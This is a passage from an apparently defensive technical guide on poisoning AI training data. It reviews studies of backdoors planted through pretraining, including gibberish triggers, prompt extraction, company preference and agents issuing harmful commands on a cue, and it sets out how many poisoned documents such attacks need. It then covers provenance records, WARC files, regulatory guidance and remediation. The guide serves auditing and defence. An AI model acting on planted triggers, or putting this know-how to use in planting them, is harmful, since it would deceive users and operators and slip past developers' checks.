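Carlini and colleagues note that earlier attacks often needed to poison 0.01% of a dataset. In LAION-400M, that would be about 40,000 images, about 40 times as many as this attack used. A maintainer who treated any smaller share as safe would therefore have accepted this attack's images.

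The damage was narrow, however. Each set of 1,000 images targeted one picture, and the misclassification test covered only ten target categories. The researchers chose the images by caption, so replacing 1,000 random images would probably have done less. An auditor who counts every image on a lapsed domain will overstate how many are useful for any one attack.

### Poison that outlasts pretraining

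Developers first pretrain a language model on web text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example conversations (instruction tuning) followed by comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). If post-training removed the effects of poisoned web pages, users would never encounter those effects.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this by poisoning the pretraining data. Their models had between 600 million and 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned, and then post-trained it on clean data.

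Researchers tried to plant four behaviours, and three were still measurable afterwards. Some models produced gibberish on a hidden cue, some revealed private instructions, and some favoured a chosen product or a false fact. The fourth, bypassing safety training, did not measurably persist. The gibberish behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned.

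Because all the models were trained on the same amount of text, this experiment can't show whether an attacker needs to poison 0.001% of a corpus or a million tokens regardless of the corpus's size. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, a hundred times as many.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two possibilities by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They trained three models for every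 combination, 72 in total.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish on a cue. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000.

| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100, even though 250 documents made up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Souly and colleagues judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four sizes. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published charts with it that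 show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and more than 400 for the others, so the larger models were no harder to poison.

The runs with half and twice the text vary the amount of clean text while keeping the model size the same. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three corpora, even though the largest had four times as much clean text as the smallest.

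Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when given a cue. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models they pretrained. The figure of 250 also refers to documents that remain in the training data after filtering.

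### Preferences and false claims

Users may find it harder to notice that a model favours one company than that it produces gibberish. Graf and colleagues trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on Dolma 3 web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival. They used three pairs of companies, including Boeing and Airbus. They tested each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to two statements that differed only in which company they favoured.

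Clean models preferred the attacker's company in 52% to 55% of comparisons. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the figure rose to between 71% and 74%. At 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

The same share of planted text had more effect on larger models, in part because they read more of it: Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter. Converting the shares into numbers of planted tokens makes the results much more regular.

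| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens (approximate) | Shift before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of planted tokens produced similar shifts, even where their share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. Graf and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is only suggestive because model size also varied. Still, it agrees with the 250-document result, which concerned a very different behaviour.

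Each run drew its planted text from only 40 short passages, so most of the planted tokens were repeats. Deduplication might remove many of them, which would make the same effect harder to achieve in practice.

False factual claims seem to need somewhat more text than gibberish does. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8 percent, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how firmly models hold false facts taught through further training, reports that the training typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible facts take more. These numbers are only a rough guide for auditors, because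 further training on a concentrated set of false documents differs from scattering them through a web corpus.

### Harmful actions

AI agents carry out tasks on a user's computer, so poisoned training data can affect what they do as well as what they write. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent issue a harmful command in response to a cue, even after three stages of clean post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned.

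In the more successful of two setups, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. In the other setup, the figures were 10.5% and 2.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 of these documents, 2,000 times the number in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, in the less successful setup, and the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as much poison, it appeared on only 0.8%. Much of the variation at these low levels is therefore probably noise from single training runs. Neither result is strong evidence about the more successful setup, which might need far less than 0.1%.

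| Behaviour | Largest model | Planted amount | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 420,000 tokens | Not tested |
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion | 1 million tokens | Still present |
| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens | Mostly gone |
| Bypassing safety training (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion | 100 million tokens | No measurable effect |
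| Harmful command (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion | 100 million tokens | Still present |

Not all the amounts in the table are minimums, since some researchers tested only a few levels. But an auditor still can't use 250 documents as a general threshold, because 2,500 had almost no effect in one of the agent tests.

### When the share matters

For a model's overall quality, the share of bad text is the more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. If $P$ is perplexity on clean text, the relative loss roughly follows a power law:

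$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage fades as the share falls. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around a well-defined optimum, $a$ should normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In the models they trained, however, the exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

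To explain this, they analysed a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A number $q$ describes how quickly such examples become rarer as they become more extreme. When the amount of data grows in proportion to the model, the exponent is

$$a = \frac{q}{q+2},$$

which is always below 1. If $q = 2$, then $a = 0.5$, and a tenth of the poison still does about a third of the damage. With far more data than the model has dimensions, the exponent becomes $2 - 2/q$, which is 1 for the same $q$, so a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. This is a theory of a much simpler system than a language model, but it warns against assuming that small amounts of bad text do negligible harm to quality.

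Adding clean text reduces $\varepsilon$ and therefore this general damage. It doesn't reduce the effect of a hidden cue in the same way, probably because the cue hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the added text gives the model few examples that contradict what it learned from the poison.

A false claim about a familiar subject is an intermediate case. A larger corpus usually contains more true statements about the subject, so an attacker might need more false ones. Graf and colleagues' token counts don't show this effect, but their corpora were small, and they tested opinions about companies, where opposing statements may be less consistent with each other than they would be for a plain fact.

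Adding clean data can sometimes make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer certain users in German, but it never did. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to less than 5%, the model answered those users in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

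Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns when the behaviour applies by contrasting the poisoned examples with the clean ones. Unrelated clean data did not create the effect by itself, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. They found similar results with other behaviours, including misaligned answers, but their language-model experiments all involved fine-tuning. Even so, an auditor who tests suspicious documents by training a small model on them alone could find nothing, although the same documents would change a model that also trained on clean ones.

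### What later training removes

Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of the preference for the attacker's company, especially in larger models. When 0.1% of the text was planted, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, and no shift remained when the poison was worded differently. Tuning removed less of the shift at the smallest planted share, where the largest model kept about a fifth of it.

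Hu and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size. Their largest model was the most likely to issue the harmful command, and its rate hardly changed after instruction tuning, going from 92.0% to 92.7% at the end of post-training.

The behaviours differ in how much they overlap with the later training. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a safety bypass, and Zhang and colleagues found no measurable bypass afterwards. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model how to respond to a cue for gibberish or an unusual command. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Its backdoor made a model respond harmfully to more than 90% of prompts with the cue, and clean preference training deactivated it. That backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, however, so the result may not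 apply to poisoned web pages.

Overlap doesn't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues found that product preferences survived both instruction tuning and preference training, but Graf and colleagues found that similar preferences mostly faded after instruction tuning alone. The two teams used different training data for both stages, and nobody has isolated the cause. Zhang and colleagues also contrast their safety result with that of Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training failed to remove backdoors planted through fine-tuning.

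More pretraining on clean text may help too. Souly and colleagues continued clean training for at least 1,700 steps after planting the switch to German, and the behaviour slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. A builder can't yet predict how much clean training would be enough.

### Untested at the largest scale

Souly and colleagues poisoned models trained from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have done this at a larger scale. The evidence suggests that larger models are at least as vulnerable to hidden behaviours, but extending that trend to the leading commercial models, which are far larger, is a guess.

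Apart from the gap in size, Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter, while developers often train for much longer. The full dataset for the original OLMo models, which Zhang and colleagues sampled, had about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. Developers also increasingly add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison fares in this stage. They also leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as subtle flaws in whatever program an agent is writing.

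Large developers could answer some of these questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless hidden behaviours in large training runs, at several levels, and check which ones remain at the end. This would measure how a known number of documents affects the developer's own model after post-training.

### One corpus, two thresholds

Suppose an auditor estimates that one hostile site owner could get 1,000 documents through filtering and into a corpus of 1 trillion tokens. If the documents average 1,680 tokens, as in the gibberish experiment, together they contain 1.68 million tokens, or 0.000168% of the corpus.

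The auditor could compare this exposure with the 0.001% poisoning rate at which gibberish survived post-training in the 2024 study. In this corpus, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or about 5,950 documents. The site owner could plant only a sixth of that, so the corpus passes. If the limit is instead 250 documents regardless of corpus size, the same exposure is four times the limit.

The size of the corpus determines which test is stricter. They agree when 0.001% of the corpus equals 420,000 tokens:

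$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{0.00001} = 42 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

| Corpus | Documents planted | Limit at 0.001% | Percentage test | Test of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 100 | 60 | Fails | Passes |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 5,950 | Passes | Fails |
| 10 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 59,500 | Passes | Fails |

For simple hidden behaviours learned from a large corpus, the auditor should use the number of poisoned documents, since the experiments that varied the size of the corpus support that measure. For general loss of quality, the poisoned share of the corpus is more informative, and 0.000168% would be a minor concern. Neither limit in the table is reliable for a harmful agent. The 1,000 documents are far fewer than the 500,000 that produced a strong effect, but nobody has found the minimum for the more successful setup.

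A builder who judges risk by percentage can make the corpus look safer by adding clean text, as the last row shows, while one who judges it by count has to remove planted documents. Cutting the 1,000 planted documents to just below 250 might not be enough, because the experiments tested nothing between 100, where the attack failed, and 250, where it worked. To get down to 100, the builder would have to find and remove 900 of them.

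## Recording where each document came from, and acting on a bad source

To find and remove 900 planted documents, a builder has to know which documents share a source. Many corpora keep a web address with each document, but an address doesn't reliably identify the source. The domain can change owners, the page can change, and the server can send different pages to different visitors. Two documents with the same address may therefore come from different people, and a harmless live page is little evidence that the copy a crawler stored last year is also harmless. The builder needs each document's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, when and how someone fetched it, and what they did to it afterwards.

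### What a usable record holds

The table lists the items worth keeping and the question each one helps answer. The last column shows a made-up record for a gardening site's page about slugs.

| Item | Question | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Where did the crawler look, and how did it find the page? | allotment.example/slugs, linked from a gardening directory, no redirect |
| Fetch time | Which version of the page is this? | 14 March 2026, 09:12:44 UTC |
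| Declared identity and network | Who did the visitor appear to be? | CorpusBot 2.1, unsigned request, from the builder's published address range |
| Response headers | What did the server declare about the page? | Status 200, HTML, last modified 2 March 2026, varies by user agent |
| Hash of the raw response | Is this still the file that the crawler received? | SHA-256, 9b41… |
| Registration history | Who could have controlled the page at that time? | First registered 2011, expired 20 November 2025, registered again 6 February 2026 |
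| Comparison fetch | Would a person have received the same text? | 62 words in the crawler's copy only, same result four days later |
| Processing | How did the page become this document? | Extractor 3.2, filters 5.0, no rewriting, hash of final text e07c… |

Together, these entries are a good reason to hold the page back. Someone re-registered the domain five weeks before the crawl, and the crawler received 62 words that a browser did not. Neither fact would be enough alone, since the new owner may be honest and many sites keep a separate version for programs. The server also declared, in the standard Vary header, that the page depends on the user agent. A dishonest site can leave that header out, so a missing header doesn't show that crawlers and browsers receive the same page.

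Such records take up little storage. At a kilobyte each, records for the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's final mix would fill about 3 terabytes. An average page in Common Crawl's August archive takes up about 44 kilobytes in compressed WARC form, so a record would add roughly 2%. Collecting the information is more work. The builder can look up registrations once per domain instead of once per page, but should do so during the crawl, because a later WHOIS query normally shows only the latest registration. Only a sample of pages will have a comparison fetch, and the builder should note in the record when a page has none.

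### What WARC files and indexes already keep

Builders can record most of this in an existing file format. IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0*, a specification from a consortium of national libraries and the Internet Archive, describes how to store the full response with its headers, the full request, the server's IP address and hashes of the content. A record at the start of the file can list the crawler's operator, software, user agent and IP address. Another type of record can store the link that led the crawler to the page, which helps an auditor trace hidden links into a maze of decoys.

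Much of this is optional, however. Every record must have an identifier, a type, a length and a time, and a stored response must also have its address. The hashes, the request and the details of the crawler may all be missing, so an auditor who is told that a dataset has the WARC files should open a few to check what they contain. ISO's 2017 edition of the standard, *Information and documentation — WARC file format*, keeps the same basic fields and adds two for the address and date of an earlier capture that a record refers to.

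Common Crawl records more than the minimum. Its *CDXJ Index* shows the stored header for one of Common Crawl's own pages, which includes the server's IP address, the encryption protocol version and two hashes, one covering the page alone and the other also covering the response headers. The header doesn't include the site's security certificate, and the 2009-era WARC format has no convention for storing one.

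Common Crawl also publishes two indexes to its archives, one for looking up individual pages and one for searching in bulk.

| Item | WARC format | Common Crawl's indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Address and fetch time | Required for a stored response | Yes |
| Crawler's identity and network | Optional | No |
| Response headers | Yes | Only a few details, such as status and file type |
| Server's IP address | Optional | No |
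| Hash | Optional, any algorithm | SHA-1 of the page |
| Registration history | No field | No |
| Comparison fetch | No field | No |
| Processing | Optional linked records | No |

The indexes are useful for finding captures but poor for explaining why they differ. The index for October 2025 lists two captures of Common Crawl's "get started" page with different hashes, made two days apart, one with "www" in the address and one without. An auditor has to open both WARC records to find out whether someone edited the page, the two addresses return different versions, or only a hidden code changed.

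SHA-1 has the same weakness as MD5, so a builder should add a SHA-256 hash when they receive the archive. They can also add the missing items, because the WARC specification allows new fields and requires software to ignore any it doesn't recognise.

### What disappears on the way to a corpus

Filtering and merging usually separate text from most of the record of where it came from. FineWeb did keep the address and fetch time of its one known tarpit page, so researchers could match the page to Common Crawl's copy. A dataset builder who starts from extracted text has no request or response headers to pass on, and someone who merges several such corpora may drop even the dates because one corpus lacks them.

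Deduplication loses information a builder may need later. Suppose allotment.example copied an honest article from another site, and the pipeline kept the copy and dropped the original. Removing allotment.example would then remove the article from the corpus. If the builder had kept a list of the addresses in each group of duplicates, they could put the original back in.

The easiest remedy is to store a pointer to the original capture with every document. The file name, position in the file and length are enough to retrieve a Common Crawl capture, according to Common Crawl's *URL Index* and its companion index. The builder should keep the pointer through every later step, including rewriting by a language model, and record the version of each tool that changed the text. The pointer works only as long as the archive keeps the capture, so a builder who can't store every raw page should at least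 store those from the domains that contribute most.

### The joint security guidance

CISA, the National Security Agency and their partners name both split-view and frontrunning poisoning in their guidance of May 2025. The guidance itself is worth reading because summaries can misdescribe the terms. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), for example, explains split-view poisoning in terms of "different subsets of the data". IC3's text of the guidance describes someone buying an expired domain and changing what a listed address returns. An auditor who relied on the law firm's wording might compare one part of a dataset with another and find nothing.

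The guidance recommends recording provenance in a signed database where entries can be added but not changed without detection. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and a lasting change, such as cropping a picture, becomes a new entry. The builder checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the builder should stop the run and audit the whole database.

These measures protect data after it arrives, so an altered page sent to the crawler would enter the database with a valid signature. Under the guidance, maintainers should also download listed data again from time to time and examine any changes. This could help reveal pages that changed over time, including after a domain got a new owner. But it would probably miss pages altered only for certain visitors, because a maintainer who always uses the same crawler and network may receive the same altered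 page every time. The guidance does not call for a second fetch as a different kind of visitor.

Some of IC3's other advice offers less protection than it seems to. It suggests that buyers require providers to formally certify that a dataset contains no known compromised data, but a provider that has never checked the data could honestly do so. It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but the 250-document experiments, published later that year, suggest that this does little against a hidden trigger.

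### The European Union's summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers who crawled the web must give their crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the months of collection and the kinds of site they visited. They must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content supplied. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a large public dataset, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, developers need to give only its name and a link.

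Suppose two developers train on the page about slugs. The first crawled it directly. If that crawl covered 33.1 million domains, as many as Common Crawl's August archive, the published list would contain about 3.3 million of them, and a small gardening site would almost certainly be left out. The second developer took the page from Common Crawl and doesn't have to list any domains. Neither developer has to disclose the exact fetch time, a hash, the change of ownership or the result of a comparison fetch.

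A summary would therefore not reveal a split view, but it could help an outside auditor look for one by requesting pages under the listed crawler names, starting with the listed domains. The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and it limited the detail to protect trade secrets. It would be unfair to call the template a failed security measure, but a completed one is not a provenance record.

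Rewritten data may be even harder to see. The template covers synthetic data but exempts the use of AI models to clean or enrich existing data, so a developer could argue that paraphrasing web pages is exempt.

Developers were slow to start publishing summaries of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five summaries in January 2026, including a Microsoft document that the company had not explicitly labelled as a summary. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss model family Apertus did best on the paper's 242 checks, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. These scores measure how well a developer completed the template, so even a perfect score would not show that anyone could trace a document.

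Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A developer who fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since found 80 summaries and criticises vague and incomplete information in them. OpenAI now publishes summaries too, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives one account of the types and quantities of data for that model and all its later releases, so an outsider could not use it to work out which release first included a particular source.

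European data protection authorities come closer to asking for a record of each document. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, recommends that developers timestamp scraped personal data and validate it before training. A timestamp would help an auditor investigate whether a site served different content on different dates, but it wouldn't show what the site served other visitors. The draft also calls for developers to collect no more personal data than they need, so a builder who keeps raw pages for audits should restrict access to them and decide in advance how long to keep them.

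### What a signature can prove

A content credential is a signed record attached to a picture, recording or other file. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program records how someone made or changed the file, adds a hash of the content and signs the result. Anyone can then check whose key signed it and whether the content has changed since. IC3 recommends credentials for tracking origins, but notes that they cannot establish whether the content is true.

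A genuine photograph can poison an image dataset if it is paired with the wrong caption. Suppose an index lists a photograph of a heron that carries the photographer's credential. The client could reject a squatter's advertisement because it would lack that credential. But if an attacker replaced the heron with a genuine, signed photograph of a vulture, the signature would be valid, since it covers the photograph and not the caption in the index. The client would detect the substitution only if the index also recorded the expected signer or, better, the hash of the original file.

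Publishers could sign web pages in a similar way, with a signature that covers the address, date and text. HTTPS, the encrypted connection most sites use, lets a browser verify the server during the visit but leaves no signature on the page for an auditor to check afterwards.

Page signatures would make expired domains less useful to attackers, since a new owner could not sign as the previous owner without that owner's key. If a site signed one version of a page for crawlers and another for people, anyone with both copies could prove that the publisher had issued both, which would help settle disputes about cloaking. Somebody would still have to fetch both versions, and the signatures would not show which was accurate. *Time* could still sign the pages that contain its advertisements for machines, and a site that signs whole pages would also sign any comment a stranger had planted there.

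Most pages and pictures on the web carry no signature, so a builder who accepted only signed material would have almost no corpus. Ordinary processing, such as resizing a picture, also breaks signatures. The builder should therefore check any signature on arrival, store the result and treat a missing signature as neutral. But if a publisher that has always signed its pages suddenly stops, the builder has good reason to check who now controls the domain.

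### Preserving the evidence and finding the copies

Suppose a reviewer reads the 62 extra words in the page about slugs and concludes that someone planted them to influence a model. The site could restore the normal page at any moment, so the builder should save the evidence before contacting the owner, by copying the stored response, the request, the comparison copies and the registration record to a separate store and hashing them all. The builder should also fetch the page again, as both a crawler and a browser.

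To save space, the WARC format lets a crawler record that a page was the same as on an earlier visit and point to that capture instead of storing the page again. Sometimes the crawler does this only because the server reported the page unchanged. The builder then has to save the earlier capture as well, and should not treat the server's report as proof.

IC3 advises against storing suspicious data. This is sensible for the database that supplies training runs, but an investigator needs the original response to show what the site sent. It is better to keep a locked copy elsewhere, unless the material is illegal to possess.

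The search for copies should start with the domain, then move on to exact hashes and near-identical text. Each method misses something. An exact hash won't match a copy with one changed comma, and a search for known text won't find new output from a service like Poison Fountain. The server's IP address and the pages that linked to the bad page may lead to other bad pages, although thousands of unrelated sites can share an IP address at a large hosting company.

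Common Crawl publishes a separate index for each crawl and puts the cost of scanning a whole month's table at about $1.50 in September 2025. At that price, searching all 104 archives behind Olmo 3 would cost roughly $156. Searching derived material takes longer, because the builder has to follow each document into filtered editions, translations, paraphrases and other people's corpora. The search should also cover models trained on any of these, and models built on those models.

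### Measuring exposure

The number of bad documents in the archive can differ greatly from the number a model read. Filters may have removed most of them, while the training schedule may have repeated others. If $n$ bad documents reached the training data, and the model read document $i$, which has $\ell_i$ tokens, $r_i$ times, then the total numbers of readings and tokens are

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \ell_i.$$

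Suppose the investigation finds 120 documents of 700 tokens each. The builder trained the model once on 80 of them and four times on the other 40, because those 40 were in a part of the corpus that the builder rated highly. Counting repeats, the model was trained on 240 documents, or 168,000 tokens, from the bad source.

These numbers are hard to compare with the experiments on hidden triggers, in which 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. The 120 separate documents are near the bottom of that range, and the 240 readings are near the top. The exposure amounts to only 40% of the tokens in the 250 documents. Nobody has established how many new documents would have the same effect as a repeated one. A cautious auditor would use the 240 readings and treat a simple hidden behaviour as possible.

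This calculation needs a log of which documents the model read and when. Without one, the builder has to assume that the model read every bad document in the corpus at the highest repetition rate used.

### Removing the documents

The builder should remove only the captures that the evidence calls into question. The record for allotment.example shows that a new registration began in February 2026, so captures from before the old one expired may be good. A block that applies only from the expiry date would keep more than a decade of the former owner's gardening advice. If the site's owner had not changed, or if the older captures also differed from what people saw, the builder would have to remove more.

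The builder should then release a new version of the dataset and keep the old version's hashes, so that people can tell which version they have. A notice listing the identifiers and hashes of the removed documents lets others find the same material in their own copies. They may not delete it, however, and anyone who merged the dataset into a larger one may be unable to find the documents if they dropped the identifiers.

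### Retraining or testing

Removing a document from the corpus does not remove its effect from a model already trained on it. The builder has four main options.

| Choice | Main cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the beginning | Another full training run, followed by post-training and evaluation | Whether the corpus contains other planted documents |
| Restart from a saved copy of the model that predates the poison | The rest of the run, followed by post-training and evaluation | The same, and whether the training log is complete |
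| Continue training on clean data | Part of a training run | How much clean training is enough |
| Test the model and keep it | Staff time and a small amount of computing | Whether the tests include the right trigger |

Restarting from a saved copy of the model often saves little training. Builders normally shuffle their data, which scatters planted documents throughout the run. If 80 documents are at random positions, the model reads the first one, on average, after 1/81 of the run, or 1.2%, so the builder would have to repeat almost all the training. Restarting saves a lot only if the bad documents all entered late, for example in a final stage of high-quality text.

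Further training on clean data takes less compute, but it had mixed results in the experiments on planted behaviours, so a builder who chooses it still has to test the model.

Tests are most useful if the planted documents reveal both the trigger and the intended behaviour. If the model then behaves normally on 1,000 independent prompts containing the trigger, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%. If the trigger is unknown, a poisoned model could give good answers to a million ordinary prompts. The builder can also train two small models, one with the suspicious documents and one without, and compare them. Both models should also train on plenty of clean data, because some poison has no effect when a model trains on it alone. A small model may not react to the poison as a large one would.

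When a developer discovers planted documents in a model's training data, it usually makes sense to test the current model and leave the documents out of the next one. Developers replace models often, and a few dozen documents with a false claim are unlikely to justify repeating a costly training run. Retraining is easier to justify if the model fails a test with the real trigger, or if it can act on users' computers and the planted documents contain commands. If the developer can't afford to retrain such a model, withdrawing it or removing its ability to run commands would limit the harm until the next model is ready.

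### Questions for judging someone else's dataset

Developers who plan to train on someone else's dataset can ask its maintainer for the same records. A useful first step is to pick twenty documents at random and ask for the raw responses behind them, since the maintainer can't prepare those in advance. A maintainer who admits that something wasn't recorded is more helpful than one who gives a vague assurance, because the developers can then plan for the gap.

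| Question | A weak answer | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Who fetched the pages, when, and from which network? | "It is all publicly available web data." | The public may have seen different pages |
| Can we see the raw response behind this document? | A link to the live page | The page or its owner may have changed |
| What do the hashes cover, and when did you compute them? | "Every file has a checksum." | The checksum may cover only the list of addresses, or a file that was already altered |
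| How did you check for cloaking? | "We opened some pages and they looked normal." | A browser receives the version meant for people |
| How many domains have changed hands since collection? | "Nearly all the links still work." | A new owner's links work too |
| How long had the Wikipedia edits been in place? | "We used the latest dump." | The dump may contain edits that lasted only minutes |
| Which sites refused your crawler? | "We respect robots.txt." | The buyer still doesn't know what is missing |
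| How much planted test text passed your filters? | "We discard 99% of pages." | The filters may discard good and planted text at the same rate |
| Which addresses did deduplication and merging remove? | "We kept the best copy." | Nobody can restore the original if that copy turns out to be bad |
| How would you trace and withdraw a bad source? | "Write to us and we will fix the next release." | Existing copies and models remain affected, and their users may never hear about it |
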